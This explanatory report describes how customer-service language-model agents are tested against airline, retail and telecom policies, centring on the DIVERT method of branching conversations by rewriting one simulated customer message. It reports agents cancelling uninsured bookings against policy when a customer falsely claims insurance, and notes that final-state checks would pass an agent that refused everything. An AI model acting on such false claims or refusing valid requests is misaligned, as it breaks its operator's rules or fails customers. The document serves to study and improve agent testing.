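# Testing customer-service agents by reusing conversation prefixes and changing single user turns

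## How customer-service agents are tested against a policy

A customer-service agent is a large language model that a company has connected to its records so that it can handle customers' requests in conversation. The agent can look up an order, move a booking or pay a refund by issuing tool calls, which are structured commands that the company's software carries out. The company also gives it a policy, a set of written rules on matters such as who may cancel a ticket and how the agent must verify a customer's identity. An agent that refunds tickets against the policy costs the company money, and one that refuses valid claims loses it goodwill or worse. Companies therefore try to find out before launch how often an agent will make either mistake.

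Usually, a second language model plays the customer, working from a brief the agent cannot see. The two models exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation, and a program then scores what the agent did. Because both models vary in their behavior from run to run, evaluators repeat each conversation several times. Most of the repetitions open alike, with a greeting, a request for a booking number and a look at the record. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) introduced DIVERT, a method from IBM Research that saves the conversation partway through, changes one customer message and continues from there.

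### The parts of a test

DIVERT and several related systems build on τ-bench, a set of test conversations from the AI company Sierra. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) sets its tests in two invented businesses, an online shop and an airline. The airline has a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent cannot see the database directly. It has six tools that change records, such as one that cancels a reservation, and seven that do not. The policy is in the agent's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins.

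Each of the 50 airline tasks has an answer key and a brief that gives the simulated customer a name, a goal and some preferences. The key lists the database changes that a correct agent would make and, in some tasks, facts that the agent must tell the customer. The agent sees neither the brief nor the key, and the simulated customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. A trajectory is the full record of one conversation, including messages, tool calls and tool results.

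*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) revised both businesses and added a third, a telephone company, where the simulated customer has tools too. For example, the agent cannot switch off airplane mode on the customer's phone, so it has to get the customer to do it. The researchers combined small faults of this kind into 2,285 possible tasks and kept 114. The success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks was 18 percentage points lower when it had to work through the customer than when it had all the tools itself.

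### The cancellation rule

The rest of this report uses the example of an airline customer who wants to cancel reservation EHGLP3, a basic economy booking that is more than 24 hours old and has no travel insurance. This task is one of the worked cases on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* results page. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models and continuously runs the airline tasks on them.

In the version of the policy that Barres and colleagues print, the agent must first obtain the customer's user ID, the reservation number and the reason for cancelling. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent cannot help and must transfer the case to a human. Otherwise it may cancel if at least one of these conditions holds:

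- the customer made the booking within the last 24 hours;
- the airline cancelled the flight;
- the booking is in business class;
- the customer has travel insurance, and the insurance covers the reason for cancelling.

Insurance costs $30 per passenger, and customers can buy it only when they book. It gives a full refund for cancellations due to health or weather. After the first day, economy passengers who fall ill can cancel only if they have insurance, and those whose plans change cannot cancel even if they have it.

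For EHGLP3 none of the conditions holds, so the agent should refuse, even if the customer claims to be ill or to have bought insurance. The agent can look up the time of booking, the cabin, the insurance and the flight's status in the database, but not whether the customer is ill. On an insured economy booking, the decision therefore depends on the reason the customer gives, and an evaluator who changes "I have the flu" to "my meeting moved" turns a permitted cancellation into a prohibited one.

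Some tools enforce the policy's rules by returning an error, for example when the agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. The cancellation tool does not check whether the policy allows a cancellation, and the policy requires the agent to verify the conditions itself before using the tool. Rules like these are hard to guess from common sense. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the instructions of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, its success rate on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. On the shop tasks, where the rules are closer to what most people would expect, removing the policy lowered its success rate by only 4.4 points.

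### Scoring the final state

When the conversation is over, a program compares the database with the state that a correct agent would have left behind. This is the final-state check. In τ-bench the score of a run is a product,

r = r_action × r_output,

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one and 0 if it is not, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of information. There is no partial credit. On OpenRouter's system the program replays the tool calls in the answer key on a fresh copy of the database, computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the contents) for that copy and for the agent's database, and compares the two. It then searches the agent's messages for the required strings. In one task an agent correctly moved five reservations from business class to economy, told the customer that this saved $14,965 when the true figure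 was $23,553, and scored zero.

The list of correct changes for EHGLP3 is empty, so a run passes if the database is unchanged at the end. In one run, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, retrieved a record of an old basic economy booking with no insurance. It cancelled the booking anyway and promised a $208 refund, and the run failed. In another run of the same task, the model cited the 24-hour rule and refused to cancel, and the run passed.

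This check costs almost nothing to run and lets the agent and customer word things as they like, so long as the final records are correct. It requires more work from the people who write the tasks, because each brief must allow only one correct final database. If a customer has two credit cards and the brief states no preference, different runs would produce different databases. To find such gaps, Yao and colleagues ran every shop task at least 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and rechecked the briefs of tasks with few or no successes. They concede that a run can pass even if the agent broke a rule along the way, for example by acting without the customer's explicit confirmation.

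τ²-bench widens the menu. A task there may also call for certain tool calls to appear in the trajectory, or for a statement about the conversation to hold, and its designers choose which criteria apply. The telecom tasks use only assertions about the end state, such as that the customer's phone has service again.

### Repeated runs and pass^k

GPT-4o mini's two attempts at EHGLP3 show why a single run is weak evidence. The database always returns the same result for the same tool call on the same records, so all the variation comes from the two language models, which choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 a model should always pick the most likely next word. Yao and colleagues set it to 0 for the agent and 1 for the customer, and ran each task at least three times for their main results. Barres and colleagues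 set it to 0 for both and ran each task four times. Their scores still fell as they required more successes in a row, which can happen only if an agent succeeds at some tasks in one run and fails at them in another.

To measure this inconsistency, Yao and colleagues defined pass^k (read "pass hat k") as the probability that k independent runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. Its counterpart in code generation, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits a programmer, who can test ten attempts and keep the one that works. A customer-service agent gets only one attempt with each customer and has to succeed consistently, so pass^k is the more relevant measure.

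If an agent succeeds at a task in 90% of independent runs, the probability of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. At 99% per run, it is about 92%.

A task's true success rate is unknown, so pass^k is estimated from n runs, of which c succeeded. The unbiased estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If three of four runs succeed, three of the six possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.5. The estimate of pass^4 is 0 because the only set of four includes the failure.

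The figure of 43% assumes that the agent has a 90% chance of solving each task. An agent that always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%. Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases. GPT-4o solved 61% of the shop tasks on average in 2024. If it had had that same chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, but Yao and colleagues measured a little under 25%. So it was nearly certain to solve a good share of the tasks and nearly certain to fail others, while its results on the rest varied from run to run. Repetition matters most for the tasks with varying results, since one run is enough to expose a task that always fails.

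### Scores in late 2026

Two of the three domains leave little room to measure further improvement. The models of 2025 solved between a third and a half of the telecom tasks, while LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* leaderboard lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%. The same model led the shop tasks with 91.9% in August 2026, according to AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* ranking.

Progress on the airline tasks has been slower. The best score in OpenRouter's table, last updated with a run on November 20, 2026, is 80.0%, achieved by GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced. The order at the top means little because 28 entries score between 76% and 80%, and a single model's score commonly varies by two or three points between runs. Since so many different models score at or just below 80%, faults in the tests probably account for some of the remaining 20%. Barres and colleagues had people read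 100 airline conversations and found that in 13 of them the simulated customer had made a mistake that made the task impossible to complete.

Averages also hide the unsteadiness that pass^k was meant to expose. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, ran three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google four times on each airline task and split the tasks into 24 that call for a refusal and 26 that call for a change to the records. Their paper proposes an extra checking model, but these are the results without it:

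| Model | pass^4, all 50 tasks | Refusals right in all four runs | Changes right in all four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 18 of 24 | 5 of 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 23 of 24 | 13 of 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 18 of 24 | 6 of 26 |

None of these models is its maker's newest, and the exact figures will become outdated. The gap between the last two columns is more interesting. Leaving the database alone four times in a row is easier than making a permitted change four times with every detail right. When no change is the correct outcome, a final-state check also passes an agent whatever its reason for leaving the database alone, so an agent that refused every request would get many of those 24 passes.

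### Shared openings

Running every task many times is expensive, and much of the expense goes to repeating the same opening messages. In the cancellation task, the policy requires the agent to obtain the user ID, the reservation number and the reason before it can decide anything. Four runs will therefore begin with much the same few messages and then diverge. In one, the agent refuses and the customer gives up. In another, the customer argues and the agent transfers the call. In a third, the agent gives way and cancels. The runs form a tree with a single trunk, and Nakash and colleagues take this structure as their starting point.

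An evaluator who wants to study the point where the runs diverge can resume from there instead of starting over. The branch point (Nakash and colleagues call it a "junction") is the customer message that the evaluator replaces, and the prefix is everything before it. Resuming requires a snapshot, a saved copy of everything the conversation depends on, including the database as well as the text. If the agent added a suitcase to the booking before the customer brought up the cancellation, for example, a fresh database would not match the conversation so far. A branch is the new continuation from the snapshot with the changed message in place, and a full run is a conversation that starts from the first message.

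A branch avoids generating the prefix a second time and can also avoid some of the computation needed to read it. As a language model reads, it computes intermediate values, called keys and values, for every token (a word or piece of a word) and uses them to process later tokens. Servers store these in memory, in the KV cache, and can reuse them for another request that begins with the same text. But each token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it, so if two requests differ near the start, the server can't reuse anything after that point, even where the wording is the same again. For example, "I want to cancel my flight" and "Hi, I want to cancel my flight" mean the same thing to an agent, but the server must compute the second from scratch.

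Nakash and colleagues found that independent full runs of the airline tasks had on average 0.59% of their tokens in exactly matching prefixes, compared with 34.80% for branches. The first figure almost certainly covers only the conversations, because every run starts with the same policy and tool descriptions, which a server could reuse in any case. They measured only overlap and did not time a server or record its memory use.

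### Changing one message

Researchers were replacing single customer turns before these agents existed. Li, Yavuz and colleagues (2020), in *CoCo*, did this to test dialogue state trackers, the component of earlier booking systems that turned a conversation into a list of wishes such as "food: British, time: 18:00". They took a conversation up to some customer turn and dropped, added or changed items in the list for that turn. A language model then wrote a customer message to match the new list, and a filter removed messages that did not fit. Because the researchers changed the list first, they knew the right answer for every new message. The trackers did far worse on these messages. In the largest drop, the share of turns for which a tracker got the entire list right fell from 49.4% to 18.6%, whereas paraphrasing the original messages lowered accuracy by at most 2%.

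Their test ended when the tracker produced its list for the replaced turn, with no reply to the customer. An agent test continues for many more turns, and chance can affect each of them. Suppose an agent wrongly cancels booking EHGLP3 in one run out of five, whatever the customer says. In the original run it refused. The evaluator goes back and has the customer insist that the booking was insured, and this time the agent cancels. The new message may have swayed the agent, or it may have cancelled by chance.

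The evaluator performed an intervention there by changing the message and letting the conversation continue with fresh randomness. An intervention shows what can happen after the new message and, with enough repetitions, how often. A strict counterfactual concerns one particular run. The evaluator changes only the message and keeps every random draw the same, so any difference in the outcome must come from the message.

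A strict counterfactual is hard to arrange for language models because the random draws must stay the same when the message changes. The draws come from a random seed, a number that sets their sequence, which Nakash and colleagues store in their snapshots. But a seed reproduces the draws only if the model's server accepts it and computes in exactly the same way each time, which commercial services often do not guarantee. Even then, the replies soon differ in length after a changed message, so the draws fall on different words and the evaluator has to decide what "the same draw" means. Unless the evaluator has settled both points, a branch is an intervention rather than a strict counterfactual.

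## Branching a booking conversation at one customer message

DIVERT automates this kind of intervention. Nakash and colleagues first have the agent and the simulated customer complete several conversations about the same task, and their program saves a snapshot before every customer message. A language model then reads one of these conversations and picks a customer message to replace. A model writes three alternatives, and the program keeps the one least similar to the original. It then restores the snapshot saved just before the original message and continues the conversation with the new message.

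The evaluator chooses the number of full runs per task (R), the number of branches per task (B) and the number of alternative messages (K), which is 3 in all the main experiments. In plain pseudocode:

```
for each task:
    pool = R full runs, with a snapshot before every customer message
    repeat B times:
        take the next trajectory from the pool, in rotation
        ask a model which customer message, j, to replace
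        ask a model for K alternatives to message j
        keep the alternative least similar to message j
        restore the snapshot from just before message j
        insert the alternative and run the conversation to its end
        add the new trajectory to the pool
```

The published listing has a single pool for all tasks. The version above gives each task its own pool, since a branch has to start from a conversation about the same task. With eight full runs and four branches, an evaluator gets 12 trajectories per task.

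Each new trajectory joins the pool, so a later branch can start from it. Nakash and colleagues take the trajectories in rotation because favoring runs where the agent had already failed would bias the search.

### What a snapshot contains

The program takes a snapshot when the customer is about to reply, so a new message can go in without altering anything before it. Each snapshot holds:

- the messages so far, with every tool call and its result;
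- the agent's internal state, including any notes it keeps between turns;
- the simulated customer's state;
- the database and the rest of the environment, as the tool calls so far have left them;
- the definition of the task;
- the test program's own bookkeeping, such as whose turn it is, the number of steps and errors so far, and the random seed.

The shop policy in Barres and colleagues' paper shows what could go wrong if the program saved the text but not the database. An agent may change the items in a pending order only once, and afterwards it can neither change nor cancel that order. Suppose a customer swaps a shirt for a larger size and then asks about delivery. If the evaluator replaces the delivery question with a request to cancel the whole order, the agent should refuse.

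If the program restored only the text, the agent would read that it had already changed the shirt, but in the database the order would still be in its original state and could be cancelled. The agent might then cancel it, and the evaluator would record a failure caused by the test itself. Even if the agent refused to cancel, the run would fail the final-state check because the new shirt would be missing from the database.

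In the telephone tasks, the customer's phone also has a state, so if the customer has already switched off airplane mode, a branch must start with it off. Replaying the recorded tool calls on a fresh copy would also work in these tests, but not on a company's live system, where another customer may have bought the seat in the meantime.

The step and error counts matter because Nakash and colleagues stop a run after 100 steps or 10 errors. If a branch restarted those counts at zero, the agent would be allowed more steps and errors than in a full run. A second, readable file identifies the parent snapshot and records both versions of the message and the reason for replacing it, so an evaluator can trace a failure back through the changes that led to it. Nakash and colleagues describe the restoration as exact, but other evaluators would need to confirm this on their own systems by rerunning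 branches with the message unchanged.

### Picking a message and writing its replacement

The ideal branch point is the customer message whose replacement would change the agent's later behavior the most. Nakash and colleagues write this as

i* = argmax_i Δ(agent behavior | u_i → u_i′),

where u_i is the customer's message at turn i, u_i′ is its replacement and Δ is the size of the change. They do not calculate Δ. To do so, they would have to replace every customer message in turn and run each continuation several times, and the method exists to avoid that expense.

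A language model instead guesses which message to change. It receives the customer's brief, the whole conversation with numbered turns and tool calls, and a list of the turns it may choose from. Its instructions are to find the message that would make the biggest difference if changed, while staying faithful to what the customer wants, and to return its turn number with a short reason. The temperature is 0.7, so the model can pick different messages on repeated runs of the same conversation.

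A simpler rule, such as always replacing the last customer message before the agent changes a record, might work as well. Nakash and colleagues write that their model picks better branch points than fixed positions, and cite their ablation, an experiment that adds DIVERT's parts one at a time. But every version with branches in that experiment uses the model's choice, so the experiment doesn't compare it with a fixed or random branch point.

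To replace the chosen customer message, the program gives a model the conversation, the turn number and the reason that turn was chosen. The model must write a message that fits the conversation, keeps to the customer's intent and challenges the agent in a new way. The program sends the same request three times, again at temperature 0.7, so the three answers differ only by chance.

The program then compares each answer with the original by means of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a small language model computes from a sentence, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. If φ(u) is the embedding of message u, the cosine similarity between a candidate u′ and the original u is

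sim(u′, u) = φ(u′) · φ(u) / (‖φ(u′)‖ ‖φ(u)‖).

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors, so only their directions affect the result. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. DIVERT keeps the candidate with the lowest similarity. The average similarity was 0.71 for the least similar candidates and 0.77 and 0.82 for the other two.

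A low similarity score means that the wording or subject has changed, but the agent's correct decision may be the same as before. For example, a long aside about airport parking would get a low score without changing the correct decision. "I bought insurance" and "I never bought insurance" would probably score as very similar, although a cancellation can depend on the difference.

The program also compares each new message only with the one it replaces, not with those tried in earlier branches, so two branches from the same point can test nearly the same thing. Nakash and colleagues call the method "coverage-guided", but the procedure doesn't track which policy rules the branches have already tested.

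### A customer who claims to have insurance

Nakash and colleagues illustrate the method with an airline task much like EHGLP3. According to the simulated customer's brief, Anya Garcia booked a flight, bought insurance for it, is now ill and wants to cancel for a refund. Her reservation record shows no insurance. The task tests whether the agent denies the cancellation when a customer lies about having insurance, but the brief given to the model playing Garcia doesn't indicate that the claim is false.

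In the original run, Garcia doesn't have her policy number to hand, so she offers a PDF receipt instead and asks the agent to look at the attachment and go ahead. The agent checks the reservation and tells her it found no insurance. When she insists, it transfers her to a human without cancelling anything, and the run passes.

The model that picks branch points chose the message about the receipt. Its stated reason was that the agent still lacked proof of insurance at that point and could skip verification and cancel if the customer provided "the confirmation number". In the new message, Garcia gives an insurance confirmation number and adds that the receipt links the insurance to her reservation. This time the agent accepts that she has insurance, asks her to confirm the cancellation, and cancels the reservation when she does.

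The agent broke the rule on insured cancellations. The insurance covers illness, but Garcia didn't have it, and the agent should have relied on the record instead of what she said. The agent did follow the rule requiring the customer's explicit confirmation before any change to the database. That rule protects customers from changes they did not ask for, but it doesn't protect the airline from a customer who wants a prohibited refund.

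The original run also had a flaw, although Nakash and colleagues count it as following the policy. The version of the policy that Barres and colleagues print requires the agent to deny requests that violate it, and allows a transfer only when the agent cannot handle the request with its available actions. Once the agent had found no insurance, it should have refused the request instead of transferring the customer. Some managers might prefer the transfer, since the record may be wrong when a receipt contradicts it. The final-state check treats the two outcomes alike because neither changes the bookings.

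Starting from the same conversation state, the agent cancelled an uninsured booking in one run and refused to in the other. Each message was run only once, so chance could account for the difference.

### Facts that are not in the brief

The new message includes an invented insurance number, since Garcia's brief contains none. The brief does give a confirmation number for the booking, and the stated reason for the branch point may have referred to that. The prompt for the new message, as Nakash and colleagues print it, has no place for the brief, so the model that wrote the message may have made up an insurance number because it lacked that information. The original message was no more faithful to the brief. It refers to a receipt that the brief doesn't mention, and Garcia puts the price of the insurance at $300, which is impossible under a policy that charges $30 per passenger and allows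 at most five passengers per booking.

Such inventions go against the design of the underlying tests. Barres and colleagues instruct the simulated customer never to make up information, to treat anything missing from the brief as unknown, and to end the conversation if it cannot continue without that information. They kept the ban on made-up information in a September 2026 benchmark in which a model has to build the service agent itself. DIVERT's prompt for new messages contains no such ban. If anything, the method encourages inventions, because a made-up detail is an easy way to challenge the agent and to make the message differ more from the original.

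Whether an invented detail spoils a test depends on what the agent can check. In Garcia's case it does little harm, because the reservation has no insurance. The agent should refuse whatever number she quotes, so the answer key is still correct. Real customers also quote wrong numbers, for instance from a policy they bought elsewhere. The agent's failure is therefore real, although the example doesn't show how often real customers would trigger it.

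An invented detail does more damage when the agent has to rely on the customer's word, as it does for the reason behind a cancellation on an insured economy booking. Suppose the brief gives a change of plans as the reason, so the answer key lists no changes, but the new message says the customer has the flu. The final-state check would then count a correct cancellation as a failure, because the key is based on the original reason. An evaluator who allows such messages has to decide the right answer for each one. Li and colleagues avoided this by changing the list of wishes before the message.

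A made-up identifier can also end a conversation that the agent was handling well. In an example from *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a simulated shopper gives an order number that its brief does not support. The agent looks it up, finds nothing and asks the shopper to check it. The shopper replies that it has no other number and leaves, and the run scores 0 even though the agent made no mistake.

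*Beyond IVR* (2026), a benchmark of how well support agents follow business rules, describes a case with the opposite effect. When the agent asked how the customer wanted to pay, the simulated customer chose a credit card, although its brief contained no payment method. The conversation therefore continued when it should have stopped.

Nakash and colleagues checked whether their new messages kept to the task. They gave a judge model the purpose of an airline task and a single customer message, and asked whether the message pursued the same core goal. The model classified 28.12% of the original messages and 25.27% of the replacements as not pursuing it. The researchers read a sample of these classifications and agreed with them. The replacements therefore do not seem to stray from the goal more often than the simulated customer's original messages.

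This check would not catch an invented fact. The judge had neither the brief nor the database and was told to consider only the core goal, which a message with an invented insurance number can still serve. The high rate for the original messages may also have to do with how the benchmark words its purposes. The stated purpose of Garcia's task is that the agent denies the cancellation, and it is hard to say whether a customer who asks for a refund is trying to achieve that. Nakash and colleagues checked only the airline tasks because the shop and telephone tasks state no purpose.

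### Choosing a branch point with the ending in view

The model that picks the branch point reads the whole conversation, including what comes after the message it chooses. Garcia's message about the receipt looks routine unless one knows that the agent will next check the reservation and that the outcome depends on what it finds, so a model that read only up to the receipt would have had less reason to choose that message. The drawback is that the branches target the weak points of particular runs. This helps a company find faults to repair, but it makes the share of failed branches a poor guide to how often customers will encounter those faults.

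It is less clear what the model that writes the new message is given. In the main text, Nakash and colleagues say it receives the conversation up to the branch point, the purpose of the task and the customer's backstory. In the appendix, they say they put the full trajectory into the prompt. The prompt they print has placeholders for the turn number, the reason and the conversation, but none for the purpose or the backstory. It also instructs the model to focus on one numbered turn, which would hardly be necessary if the conversation stopped there. The discrepancy appears in both the April 2026 preprint and the version that the Association for Computational Linguistics published in July.

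The difference matters because a real customer does not know what the agent will do next. If a model is given Garcia's whole conversation, its input includes the agent looking up the reservation and finding no insurance, so it can write a message that tries to preempt that finding.

Cutting the conversation at the branch point would not remove all of this knowledge, because the stated reason reveals some of it. In Garcia's case, the reason effectively explains how to make the agent skip its check. The conversation also includes the results of the agent's earlier tool calls, which the simulated customer never sees. An evaluator who wants only messages a customer could have written would have to supply the brief and withhold the later turns, the agent's tool results and the stated reason.

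### Identity checks in the shared opening

Nakash and colleagues argue that the start of a conversation can be reused because greetings, authentication and other early turns have little impact on later decisions. This is plausible for the airline. The agent must obtain a user ID, but the policy requires no further proof of identity, so the agent has little to get wrong.

The shop's policy, which Barres and colleagues print, is stricter. The agent must find the customer's account by email address, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already given a user ID. It must also deny any request that concerns another customer. An agent that breaks these rules could cancel another customer's order or reveal their address.

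A branch inherits whatever happened before it. If the agent accepted a bare user ID in the original run, every later branch from that run starts with a customer the agent never properly identified, and the final-state check does not detect this. If the agent did identify the customer correctly, no later branch tests how it would have reacted to a wrong zip code.

Reuse also means that the agent goes through the opening fewer times. If eight of ten full runs are replaced with branches that start after the identity check, only the remaining two full runs test that check.

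DIVERT allows early branch points, so the model may pick the message in which the customer gives a name and zip code. But simulated customers usually give correct details, so that part of a conversation tends to show few signs of trouble. Nakash and colleagues do not report how often the model chose such a message. In the shop tests, the reused opening averaged 42.5% of a branch's tokens, so most branches probably began after the identity check.

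Results from voice agents suggest that authentication is more than a formality. *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark of agents that speak with customers, found that authentication was the main bottleneck on tasks that agents could solve in writing but not by voice. The agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and without the right account they could do nothing else. Agents that read typed messages don't have this particular problem.

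*VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) also tested voice agents, which passed its verification requirement on 99.0% of the scored calls but made the required account changes correctly on only 54.8%. The requirement covers only whether the agent respected the restriction on account access, so an agent that did nothing because it could not make out the caller's name would pass and still fail the customer. The high pass rate can be reconciled with the previous test's result if voice agents seldom give the wrong person access but often deny it to the right person.

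An evaluator using DIVERT can make up for the reduced testing by reserving some branches for the message in which customers identify themselves. Replacing a correct zip code with a wrong one there would show whether the agent still opens the account.

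## What branching found on airline, retail and telecom tasks, and what it cost

Nakash and colleagues tested DIVERT on 50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks. Their main results cover two agents, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An appendix adds Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-OSS-120B also simulated the customer in all but one small experiment. The agent ran at temperature 0 and the customer at 0.7.

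The results use two measures, failed trajectories per 100,000 tokens generated by the agent and coverage, the number of tasks with at least one failure. The first rises when runs fail more often, but also when they get shorter. Adding runs can never lower coverage, so coverage should only be compared between methods that used the same number of tokens or ran the same number of conversations.

### Results for the same number of tokens

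With GPT-OSS-120B as the agent, eight full runs of each airline task took about 1.5 million agent tokens and found failures in 41 of the 50 tasks. Two full runs and eight branches took about 1.4 million tokens and found failures in 44. Two full runs alone found failures in 37, so adding six full runs found failures in four more tasks, while adding eight branches found them in seven more.

The published results allow similar comparisons for the other domains and for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

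| Agent | Domain | Eight full runs: failing tasks (tokens) | With branches: failing tasks (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Airline | 41 (1.5M) | 2 full runs + 8 branches: 44 (1.4M) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Retail | 88 (2.8M) | 5 full runs + 4 branches: 95 (2.8M) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Telecom | 92 (3.1M) | 6 full runs + 4 branches: 98 (3.0M) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Airline | 35 (1.4M) | 5 full runs + 4 branches: 38 (1.4M) |
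| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Retail | 75 (2.6M) | 5 full runs + 4 branches: 90 (2.5M) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Telecom | 85 (2.5M) | 5 full runs + 4 branches: 95 (2.3M) |

Branching does better in every row, by a few tasks for GPT-OSS-120B and by as many as 15 for Gemini. Nakash and colleagues label the token figures as totals, but these figures match the agent's tokens alone. With the simulated customer's tokens and those used to choose and write new messages included, both methods in the first row use about 2.2 million tokens, so the comparison still holds.

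The result is less consistent when the number of conversations is the same. With ten conversations per task and GPT-OSS-120B as the agent, a mixture of five full runs and five branches found failures in more tasks than ten full runs did in all three domains (44 against 42, 98 against 90 and 101 against 96). With five conversations per telecom task, five full runs found failures in 90 tasks, while every mixture of full runs and branches found them in between 86 and 89. Nakash and colleagues write that branching "consistently exposes failures in more tasks" for a fixed number of trajectories, but these telecom figures contradict that. The mixtures still used fewer tokens, with one full run and four branches needing about half as many as five full runs.

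### An agent that fails nearly every task

Llama 4 Maverick failed nearly every task at least once, which left few new failures to find, so coverage could hardly distinguish the methods. A single full run of each task exposed failures in 35 airline, 102 retail and 99 telecom tasks. After eight full runs the counts were 45, 109 and 111, and four branches per task brought them only to 45, 110 and 113.

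The failure rates printed for this agent are labelled as failures per 100,000 tokens but appear to be per million. Its first 35 airline failures took 370,000 tokens to find, which is 9.5 per 100,000, but the printed figure is 94. If the printed rates are per million, adding four branches to eight full runs raised the rate on airline tasks from 9.7 to 12.5 failures per 100,000 tokens.

There are no results for agents that rarely fail, which are the ones a company preparing a launch would care about. GPT-OSS-120B failed 32 of the 50 airline tasks in its first run, whereas the best agents of late 2026 solve about 80% of those tasks and over 90% of the retail and telecom tasks. Most of their full runs would succeed, so branches would mostly start from successful conversations. Branching might then be more useful than it was here, because repeating full runs would find few failures, or a stronger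 agent might handle the changed messages correctly too. Nakash and colleagues avoided large tests of closed models because of the expense. They estimate that ten full runs and 12 branches of all 278 tasks would cost $222 with GPT-5 and $556 with Claude Opus, counting only the tokens the agent generates.

### One set of conversations

The paper gives no confidence intervals or significance tests, and all its experiments used one random seed. An increase from 41 to 44 tasks could easily be smaller or larger with a different seed.

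The results tables contain dozens of combinations of full runs and branches, almost all with results in the same direction, but these combinations are not separate experiments. On the airline tasks, the first branch adds about 164,000 tokens whether there are one, two, three or four full runs, and the second adds about 106,000 each time, so Nakash and colleagues evidently assembled the combinations from a single collection of conversations. If the branches in that collection happened to be unusually productive, every row that includes them will look good.

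They also tested GPT-OSS-120B on the airline tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the customer, to see whether the benefit depends on which model plays the customer. Adding four branches to two full runs raised failures per 100,000 tokens from 16.9 to 19.2. The coverage figures are doubtful. The counts for all nine settings are identical to those for the reverse pairing, with Gemini as the agent, although the token counts and failure rates differ. Someone may have copied the column from one table to the other.

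To estimate an interval for the difference, an evaluator could repeat the whole procedure with several seeds or recompute the difference on many random samples of the tasks. Sampling whole tasks matters because branches from the same conversation are not independent.

### What the changed message adds

Nakash and colleagues added the parts of DIVERT one at a time to find out which ones help, with GPT-OSS-120B as the agent and 12 conversations per task. The task counts are averages over the three domains, which average 93 tasks each.

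| Conversations per task | Failures per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 full runs | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 full runs + 4 branches, customer replies as usual | 15.1 | 75 |
| 8 full runs + 4 branches, a model writes a challenging message | 15.8 | 80 |
| 8 full runs + 4 branches, least similar of three such messages | 16.2 | 81 |

In the second row, the program returns to the chosen branch point and has the simulated customer answer again from its brief. The wording of the answer may change, unlike in an unchanged rerun, which keeps the original message.

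These plain branches found more failures per token than full runs, but they found failures in fewer tasks. This is probably because each branch reuses the opening of an earlier conversation, so failures that arise only in the opening have fewer chances to occur. Suppose that in one in ten conversations the customer words the first request ambiguously and the agent looks up the wrong booking. Twelve full runs have a 72% chance of including at least one such conversation (1 − 0.9¹²). Eight full runs have a 57% chance, and adding four branches that start after the agent has found the booking doesn't raise it.

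*Returning to Development States* (2026) found a similar drawback with coding agents, although it aimed to solve tasks rather than find failures. It gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, a million tokens for each attempt at a command-line task, to use on either three fresh starts or one start and up to two continuations from saved states. Across five tasks with five seeds each, continuations succeeded in 6 of 25 attempts, fewer than fresh starts did. The better choice depended on the task, though. In a follow-up experiment on one task, continuations succeeded in 67% of the attempts whose first try had failed, whereas fresh starts succeeded 38% of the time overall.

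In DIVERT, the challenging messages more than made up for the lost openings, raising the average from 75 failing tasks to 80. Nakash and colleagues also continued 1,200 conversations from the three candidate messages and confirmed that less similar messages led to less similar conversations. The average similarity to the rest of the original conversation was 0.74 for the least similar candidate, and 0.80 and 0.85 for the other two. But evaluators want to find failures, and choosing the least similar candidate added only 0.4 failures per 100,000 tokens and one failing task, which chance could explain.

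### Shorter runs or more failures

Failures per 100,000 tokens depend on two quantities:

failures per 100,000 tokens = 100,000 × f / t,

where f is the share of runs that fail and t is the average number of agent tokens per run. A method can therefore score higher without making the agent fail more often, just by generating less text per run. Nakash and colleagues do not separate the two effects. The estimates here are rough calculations from their published figures, and they assume that every planned branch was run.

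Multiplying the failure rate by the number of tokens gives back the number of failures. For one full run of each airline task, 15.7 × 2.03 is 32, which agrees with the 32 failing tasks listed. The table applies the same calculation to five conversations per task, again with GPT-OSS-120B:

| Domain | Five full runs: failed runs (tokens) | One full run + four branches: failed runs (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
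| Airline | 140 of 250 (903,000) | 143 of 250 (752,000) |
| Retail | about 250 of 570 (1.8M) | about 260 of 570 (1.3M) |
| Telecom | about 245 of 570 (1.9M) | 295 of 570 (977,000) |

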